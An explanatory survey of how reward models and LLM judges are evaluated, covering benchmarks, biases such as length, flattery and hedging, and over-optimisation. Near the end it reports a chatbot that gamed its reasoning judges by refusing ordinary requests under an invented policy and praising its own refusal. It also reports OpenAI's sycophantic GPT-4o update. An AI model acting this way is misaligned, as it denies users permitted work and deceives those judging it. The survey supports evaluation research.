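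A rule that forbids an action can serve as the reference. If an AI agent must never send a payment without approval, a program can search the agent's log for unapproved payments. The agent might break the rule and still pass if it sends the money through a tool that the rule's author forgot to include. It might also follow the rule and fail because someone approved the payment by phone and the approval isn't in the log.

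**Recorded system states.** After an agent has tidied a folder, a program can compare the remaining files with the list of files that should be there. This is more reliable than the agent's own report, but it checks only the end result. Kumar and colleagues note that agent benchmarks mostly score the outcome and not the steps. An agent that copied private files to an outside server before tidying the folder would pass, unless the test also checked its network log.

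## How often the methods agree

Pair-level agreement is how often a reward model picks the same answer from a pair as a person does. Model-level agreement is how closely its ranking of chatbots matches the ranking from people's votes. Model-level agreement can be nearly perfect even when pair-level agreement is poor.

### Single answers and whole models

Suppose people compare three chatbots, X, Y and Z, on 100 prompts per pairing. They prefer X to Y on 60 prompts, Y to Z on 60, and X to Z on 70. A reward model judges the same answers and produces the same totals, so its ranking and win rates match theirs.

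A reward model and people may each prefer X to Y on 60 of 100 prompts, but not on the same 60. If the model's choices are otherwise unrelated to people's, both will choose X on 36 prompts (0.6 × 0.6 × 100) and Y on 16 (0.4 × 0.4 × 100), so they will agree on 52. They will also agree on 52 for Y and Z, and on 58 for X and Z. The average is 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Real judges show the same gap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes involving 20 chatbots. The rank correlation in this table is 1 if the judge ranks the chatbots in the same order as people do and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

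| Judge | Same choice as the voter | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Eurus-RM-7B (reward model) | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| Rule based only on length | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 56.6% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model matched fewer human votes than the length rule did, but it ranked the chatbots in almost the same order as people did. Its mistakes probably favoured no particular chatbot, so they cancelled out over thousands of pairs, whereas the length rule's mistakes consistently favour wordy chatbots.

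A judge that is often wrong about single answers could still help a team choose between two versions of a chatbot, if the team tests enough prompts. It would be a bad choice for deciding whether one answer about bleach is safe to show to a user.

### Votes and correct answers

Human votes make up half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The team removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as harmful, so a reward model's agreement with these votes is weak evidence of how well it judges safety.

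The other half tests correctness with 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks on general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. A single chatbot wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a program or answer key determined which were correct. The researchers mostly dropped prompts that the chatbot almost always got right or almost always got wrong. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same chatbot, so they couldn't do well just by recognising the style of a stronger model.

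Athene-RM-70B chose the correct answer 69% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as an LLM judge, reached 68% with one set of instructions and 59% with another. Most of the other reward models scored between 60% and 64%.

Some reward models did worse than guessing on code. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model, chose the correct program 49% of the time, and InternLM2-7B-Reward did so 44% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer gave 31%, so the correct answer was usually the shorter one. The same rule matched almost 60% of human votes, so a judge that learned to favour length would agree with human votes more often but choose the correct program less often.

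### Nine reward models put to use

Frick and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is for training. They used one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and scored every answer with nine reward models. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained nine copies of the chatbot with DPO, each on the pairs from a different reward model.

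In September 2024 the researchers put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B ranked first among the nine with 1,216 points, against 1,178 for the original chatbot, a lead equivalent to winning about 55% of head-to-head votes. Four copies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Four of the paper's authors had also helped develop Athene, but voters did not know which model wrote each answer.

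Pair-level agreement with human votes best predicted these results, while model-level agreement predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked chatbots well, produced one of the four copies that didn't improve. This makes sense because training depends on choosing between answers from the same chatbot, so knowing which chatbots are popular doesn't help.

A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted training success better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a chatbot in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated negatively with training success.

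The study reports a correlation of 0.77 between its benchmark and the popularity of the trained chatbots. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.95. The study also compared many possible measures on the same nine models, so the best one probably did well partly by luck.

### RewardBench 2

Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench. The newer benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real user prompts that hadn't appeared in earlier tests.

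In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the original's pairs. The test is also harder because a judge must rank the right answer above all three wrong ones. A judge that gets 90% of pairs right would do this only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

The table below gives the highest score in each domain among the leading judges in the paper. The figures are from 2025, so they don't show which judges lead now.

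| Domain | Prompts | How the right answer was determined | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree | 87.2% (LMUnit, Qwen version) |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the instruction | 66.3% (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check | 89.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, then a manual check | 96.9% (Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2) |
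| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers came from altered prompts | 98.4% (Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B) |
| Ties | 102 | Written by hand with help from AI models | 90.6% (LMUnit, Llama version) |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the best average, 84.1%, with only 8 billion parameters. LMUnit, an LLM judge trained to mark answers against short written tests, came second with 82.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, averaged 79.5%.

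The average is hard to interpret because it combines agreement with different methods. The factuality score measures agreement with two LLM judges, the instruction score with a reference check, and the safety score with rubric grading. A reward model that averages 80% could be excellent at identifying refusals and poor at detecting answers that ignore an instruction.

Focus tests whether a judge notices that an answer is off topic. One prompt asks for arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its later effects. Judges may score highly on Focus because the mistake is obvious once they compare the answer with the question.

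Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If "red" scores 3, "green" 1 and "brown" 0.5, the order is correct, but red is 2 points above green and green is only half a point above brown, so training a chatbot on these scores would mostly teach it to say "red".

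### The safety subset

Malik and colleagues took the safety prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a chatbot should not fully comply with. They left out categories where people disagree about what a chatbot should do. Each remaining prompt has one answer that declines, at least in part, and three that comply. For example, one prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer refuses and explains the health risks.

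Most recent chatbots already refused these requests, so the researchers collected many of the wrong answers from weaker models or used special instructions to make models comply. A refusal is usually easy to tell from full compliance, which may explain why 17 of the 21 leading judges scored above 90%.

This design doesn't test whether a reward model is too cautious. A model that always preferred the refusal could score close to 100%, but on the cleaning question it would rank answer A, the flat refusal, above answer C, the correct list. The original RewardBench includes harmless questions that a chatbot should answer, so a team worried about excessive caution would learn more from those questions than from the newer safety score.

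### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how useful a reward model is. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot at an early stage of training, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the correlation between average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

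The researchers chose a fairly weak chatbot because stronger ones gave less informative results. The stronger chatbots wrote so many correct answers that a reward model had little to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for a current chatbot. None of the seven tests measured safety.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that repeatedly adjusts a chatbot towards higher-scoring answers. Before training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 across nine tests.

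| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Chatbot's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the chatbot's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones from the same family | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

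The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but not the best ones for training. Training with a reward model that scored 49.8 raised the chatbot's score to 60.2, while training with the top scorer, at 72.9, raised it only to 54.5. The top scorer was also the best of the 17 at picking answers in the best-of-N test. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to model family, since a reward model worked better in training when it came from the same family as the chatbot. They found the same pattern with three other benchmarks, including Preference Proxy Evaluations.

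Best-of-N is closer to testing than reinforcement learning is, because the reward model only has to judge finished answers. Poor results in reinforcement learning are therefore not a strong reason to reject a reward model as a judge, though a good record in training doesn't show that it judges well.

### A reward model against a rubric judge

A judge given human-written rubrics did far better on the difficult pairs in RubricBench than one that wrote its own. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to close that gap in *Support Vector Rubrics* by learning criteria from human preferences.

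The SVR method starts with pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. A language model writes criteria that separate the preferred answer from the other, and these go into a shared bank. SVR then looks for pairs that it still gets wrong or only barely gets right. A language model writes plausible but worse answers to the prompts from those pairs, and SVR uses these answers to find new criteria. After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria.

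To judge two new answers, SVR first uses a small network to select six criteria based only on the prompt. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then marks both answers on each criterion. An answer gains 1 point if it passes a criterion that the other fails, and 0.25 for being the better of the two on that criterion. SVR multiplies these points by learned weights and adds them up. It learns the weights with the same kind of loss as a reward model.

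Suppose the network selected just two criteria for answers C and D. C passes on avoiding misinformation and D fails, so C gains 1.25. Both pass on friendliness, but D is better, so D gains 0.25. With weights of 0.6 for avoiding misinformation and 0.4 for friendliness, C leads by 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, D would lead by 0.10. C's lead also depends on the judge treating bleach and vinegar as dangerous together.

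SVR chose the preferred answer in 82.8% of RubricBench pairs, close to the same judge's 83.1% with human-written rubrics. Giving the selected criteria equal weights reduced accuracy to 64.3%, so the weights accounted for much of SVR's accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared SVR with Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that led RewardBench 2.

| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2 | SVR |
|---|---|---|
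| RewardBench, safety | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.7% | 72.4% |
| RubricBench, safety | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 64.1% | 81.9% |
| RubricBench, instruction following | 69.4% | 85.5% |

The reward model did clearly better than SVR on the two larger safety tests. SVR also did worse on them than GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric, which scored 91.4% and 83.3%. Only 33 of SVR's 1,024 criteria concern safety, because the training data contained few pairs about refusals. According to Sun and colleagues, Skywork's developers trained their model on data made specifically for safety. SVR did better than the reward model on the safety part of RubricBench, but that part has only about 80 pairs, and the difference was about five pairs.

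The RewardBench 2 scores for Skywork and SVR may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues say they report pairwise accuracy throughout, but the benchmark normally requires picking the one right answer out of four. Skywork's scores are nearly the same as those in Malik and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from the four-answer format. If SVR judged only pairs, it had the easier task, which would make Skywork's lead on safety even more impressive and might explain SVR's lead on precise instructions. Both judges compared pairs on RubricBench, and those results support SVR's advantage on instructions.

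SVR and the human-written rubrics had almost the same accuracy, but they often chose different answers. Both were right on 798 of the 1,147 pairs and both were wrong on 42, so they agreed on 73.2% of pairs. Two judges with the same accuracies and independent mistakes would agree on about 71.7%, so the mistakes of SVR and the rubrics were almost independent.

One disagreement involved a request to polish a self-introduction. SVR chose a neatly formatted list of suggestions, while the human-written rubric required a rewrite. In another, a user wanted a polite email. The judge using the human-written rubric chose a long reply that included topics the user hadn't requested, while SVR chose the short one.

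### Developers and judges of code

Software is a useful test case because people can care about much more than whether code runs. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers' choices in three settings, using about 500 pairs for each: automatic code completion, edits that a developer requested, and questions to a chatbot.

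The LLM judges compared the answers in each pair twice, in a different order the second time. On pairs where its verdict stayed the same, the best judge matched 68.1% of developers' choices for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. A majority of human annotators matched the original developer on 83.3%, 66.7% and 70.0% of pairs, respectively, but those figures are based on only 30 pairs per setting.

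The 67.4% on chat needs caution because it leaves out pairs where the judge, Atla Selene 1, changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. This model, which was trained to judge, scored only 24.4% on all pairs. If the lower score counts a changed verdict as a mistake, as seems likely from the two scores, the judge kept its verdict on only about 36% of pairs. Reward models give the same scores in either order, so they have no such pairs to leave out.

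The comparison would be fairer if a changed verdict earned half credit. GPT-5 mini would then get about 64% on chat and Selene 56%, while GRM-Gemma-2B, the better of the two reward models, got 53.4%. On completions, Claude Sonnet 4 would get about 65%, compared with 60.8% for GRM-Gemma-2B. Both reward models were small, with at most about 2 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

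To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues listed criteria on which answers differed, such as clarity or error handling. A language model marked which answer was better on each criterion. The researchers fitted one regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. The weights differed significantly on eight criteria across the three settings.

For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to working logic and less to clarity. In chat, judges gave more weight to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the developer's problem. One prompt was for code to count how many days in a row a stock price had been no higher than today's. Most of the judges with consistent verdicts chose the more compact program, while the developer chose the one that set the first day's value explicitly.

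These weights depend on the language model's marks, and a regression can't show why a judge chose an answer. The developers' choices also don't prove which program was correct. A judge that notices a bug the developer missed would lose a point for it, so evaluations should use code tests as well as votes.

### Agreement figures side by side

The percentages in the next table aren't a ranking of the methods, because the tasks differ in difficulty, some studies deliberately selected hard pairs, and guessing doesn't always score 50%. Only figures from the same study and task are safe to compare.

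| Methods compared | Agreement | Guessing | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors and experts | 72% to 83% | 50% | Chat, GPT-4-Turbo against weaker models | *Chatbot Arena* |
| Reward models and human votes | 56.6% to 66.6% | 50% | Chat, 20 chatbots | Frick and colleagues |
| LLM judges and human votes | 62.6% to 68.6% | 50% | The same votes | Frick and colleagues |
| Reward models and reference checks | 56% to 69% | 50% | Knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instructions | Frick and colleagues |
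| Word overlap (BLEU) and human votes | 74.2% | 50% | Chat, with five references | Chang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 and rubric-based safety labels | 96.7% | 25% | One refusal among four answers | Malik and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 and a program | 66.3% | 25% | Precise instructions, one right answer in four | Malik and colleagues |
| SVR and human preferences | 82.8% | 50% | Difficult pairs in RubricBench | Sun and colleagues |
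| SVR and a judge with human-written rubrics | 73.2% | 50% | The same pairs | Sun and colleagues |
| Best judge and developers | 56.1% to 68.1% | 50% | Three coding settings, unchanged verdicts only | Mittal and colleagues |

When Chang and colleagues compared the methods on the same pairs, reward models agreed with human votes slightly more often than BLEU did. BLEU's 74.2% in that study is higher than any reward model's agreement with votes in Frick and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different pairs. Human disagreement limits how high agreement with single votes can go, and that limit varies between sets of pairs.

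### When judges share their sources

A judge can score highly on a benchmark because it learned from the same source as the benchmark's labels. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 answers and gets 100 wrong. A judge that makes the same 100 mistakes and no others will score 100%, while a perfect judge will score 90%. For example, if the labelling model marks as correct an answer that says bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, the perfect judge loses a point for rejecting it.

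RewardBench 2 may have a mild form of this problem, because GPT-4o both labelled its factuality answers and chose the preferred answers in the Tulu data, 270,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used to train some of their reward models. They trained others on the Skywork data, 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. For each of five starting models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the version trained on Tulu scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than the version trained on Skywork, but lower on safety.

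Shared labels or a larger number of factual questions in the Tulu data could explain the advantage on factuality. Malik and colleagues reduced the risk from shared labels by having Claude check GPT-4o's labels and dropping the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but that wouldn't remove mistakes that both models make. People could check a sample of the labels against reliable sources to see how many mistakes remain.

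Developers can also adapt to a benchmark without copying its questions. Malik and colleagues trained reward models without tuning them to either version of RewardBench, and those models' scores on the two versions were closely related. The relationship was weaker for other developers' reward models, which suggests that some had become specialised in the first version. The Skywork data was selected to produce high scores on existing benchmarks.

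Sun and colleagues discarded the 4.86% of their training examples that shared a run of 13 words or symbols with the test data, but a reworded question would pass this filter. GPT-OSS-120B both wrote SVR's criteria and applied them. Four other judges still reached 77.4% to 82.4% on RubricBench with the same criteria, so SVR's success there doesn't depend on using one model for both jobs.

Preference Proxy Evaluations also took its human votes, most of its training prompts and the final vote on the nine chatbots from a single source, Chatbot Arena. Its 0.77 correlation is therefore more relevant to Arena's visitors than to other groups, such as hospital patients. Frick and colleagues recommend collecting new votes from time to time, which would expose a judge that had merely learned the old ones. Testing a judge for a different group of users would require new votes from that group.

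## Biases in reward models and the effect of training against them

A preference score comes without reasons, so researchers have tried other ways to find out what a reward model scores highly. One is to search for a written rubric that leads to the same verdicts, and another is to have the model score huge numbers of one-word answers.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). An LLM judge compares pairs of answers using a rubric, and ARGO searches for the rubric that brings the judge's verdicts closest to the reward model's. For each pair, p is the reward model's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the judge's. ARGO measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

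KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The result is zero when p and q are equal, and it grows with the difference between them. ARGO's objective is to minimize the average over all pairs.

Suppose a reward model gives D an 80% chance of beating C. With a rubric that rewards a warm tone, the judge gives D 75%, and the gap is 0.007. With a rubric about chemical accuracy, the judge gives D 30%, and the gap is 0.53. ARGO would keep the rubric about warmth because it better describes this reward model, even though it's worse for judging answers.

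The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics, choosing its own criteria and scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and each rubric gets a score for how well the verdicts match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the best ones.
4. ARGO rewrites the language model's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

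Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the general users' model ranked relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy. It described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise. The experts' rubric stressed exact instruction following, factual accuracy and short refusals of unsafe requests, and it penalised invented details. Some of the contrast may arise because the two groups saw different prompts and answers.

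On the general users' data, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' raw votes. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in individual votes, leaving a clearer pattern for a rubric to capture. However, they don't state which labels they used to score the rubrics trained on raw votes. If they scored both groups against the reward model's labels, the rubrics trained on such labels had an advantage.

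A rubric that matches the reward model on only 76% of pairs leaves out a lot of what the model rewards. ARGO also produces only one rubric per domain, which may be too coarse if the domain includes both legal documents and sales reports. Nobody has yet shown that deleting an unwanted criterion, then training a chatbot with the edited rubric, would remove the unwanted behaviour. For a tester, the rubric is most useful as a list of possible biases to test. If it mentions a confident tone, the tester can rewrite some answers to sound more confident and see whether the reward model scores them higher.

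### Scoring every word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Nine of the ten models were in RewardBench's top twenty at the time.

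Two reward models from the same developer, built on different base models, gave very different scores. The one built on Gemma scored forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's went mostly to fragments of computer code.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. The original language models had the same leanings before any preference training. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed only during the first third of training. Offsetting most of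 the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others.

The scores only partly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. On the "best" question, scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones. On the "worst" question, they separated negative words more finely on average, but only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators only for the better answer makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad ones. That would be a problem for safety testing, where the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one matters most. They didn't test this explanation by training on votes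 for the worse answer.

Common words tended to score higher. On the "best" question, this effect appeared in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. On the "worst" question, it appeared in seven models before that adjustment and eight after. Positive words are common in English, which explains much of the effect on the "best" question but not on the "worst" question.

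Some names for groups of people scored near the bottom of the reward models' rankings. In the Llama model's ranking, "homosexuals" came second to last. The researchers compared the rankings with 1.8 million choices from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two things they rank higher. Those choices put "Black people" at about number 203 out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average rank for it was 6,591. One possible reason is that such names often appear in the rejected answers of safety training data, so the models learned to mark down the name itself. A judge with this flaw could penalise a harmless answer for mentioning a group.

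EloEverything's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models weren't given. One-word answers are also very unlike a chatbot's normal output. The study therefore shows which biases to look for in full answers, but not how large they would be.

### Length, formatting, confidence and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite full answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

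The reward models chose the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People also liked the lists, so the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Over all five features, the models' choices differed from people's on 39.4% of pairs.

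In tests of flattery, LLM judges chose the more agreeable answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' overall rate was close to people's, but they still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, which the overall rate doesn't show.

The training data explains part of the pattern. All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. A reward model can learn from this that lists are good in themselves. On the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

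Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led RewardBench 2. Each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths problems. When the researchers lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing their results, an older model chose them more often, but several newer ones chose them less often. The newer models' developers had probably overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length.

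All five models penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Such a judge could give a chatbot that admits it is unsure about a drug dose a lower score than one that confidently states the wrong dose.

### Repairs and their side effects

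Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with extra training pairs. For each pair, they took a rejected answer from the original data, had GPT-4o exaggerate one of the five features, and kept the original chosen answer as the better one. This gave the reward model examples in which, for instance, the answer heavy with jargon was the rejected one.

Extra training against these biases cut the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their scores on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favoured lists and flattery no more often than people did, so the training made them favour these features too rarely.

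Fein and colleagues' repair needs no retraining. They gave a reward model the same answers with and without a hedge, and recorded the list of numbers it passes to its final layer for each one. The difference between the two groups' average lists is a direction that represents hedging. Before the final layer scored each new answer, they subtracted the part of its list that lies along this direction. If the list were (3, 4) and the hedging direction (1, 0), the final layer would receive (0, 4).

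This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The repaired models also treated hedges more sensibly. They still scored the direct answer higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but scored the hedged answer higher when they had ranked them wrongly. The method didn't work well for flattery or for bias toward particular chatbots' writing styles, probably because those biases depend on too many things for one direction to capture.

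Removing one bias can also increase the effect of another. If long, flattering and confident answers all score well and a developer penalises length, a chatbot in training can still gain by flattering the user or sounding more certain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies these two as the most likely side effects of a length correction. It also cites an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which chatbots trained with rubrics wrote longer answers. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. After correcting any bias, a tester should therefore measure all the known biases again, including those that looked harmless before.

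### Over-optimisation

Training pushes a chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation starts when a higher score no longer means a better answer.

Finding that point with human votes would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimized a chatbot for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed.

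They measured how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence again, this time between its new probabilities for answers and its original ones. The formulas use the square root of this divergence, d. The change in the gold score was

- for best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- for reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. Both depend on the reward model's size and training data.

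For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The following example uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | Distance d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing from four, although the proxy score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it also held at 60,000.

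Since ln d grows more slowly than d, the reinforcement-learning curve bends down later. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a divergence of about 7.4. But reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further from its starting point. Adding a penalty for moving away had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Larger proxies and more preference data improved the results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

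Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from random error. If a score is the sum of quality and random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then answers that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the proxy must have another kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that makes answers worse when overused.

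*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the approach with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its new formula also includes the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Training directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits such methods. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

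### Judges that reason

A judge that writes out its reasoning should be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before giving a score and others didn't. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three small chatbots.

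Every chatbot trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up over-optimised. The training judge gave most of them close to the maximum score while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and neither rubrics written by the gold judge nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

With reasoning judges, the gold score also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the chatbots were deceiving both judges, which the scores alone did not show. One chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused ordinary requests, cited an invented policy against each one, and then praised its own refusal. Asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that the rules forbade it to write essays. The researchers checked 100 of its answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

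The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with a fixed baseline, the chatbot scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. The two chatbots based on Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the trick doesn't always transfer as easily.

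Testing the judges in advance gave little warning. In this table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the gold judge before any chatbot training.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Final gold scores of the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning as examples | 86.0 | Low |
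| 4B, reasoning, with those examples | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with those examples | 89.3 | High |

The judges in the last two rows learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. They probably copied some of its weaknesses too, which would explain why answers that fooled them also fooled the gold judge into giving high scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

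The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes.

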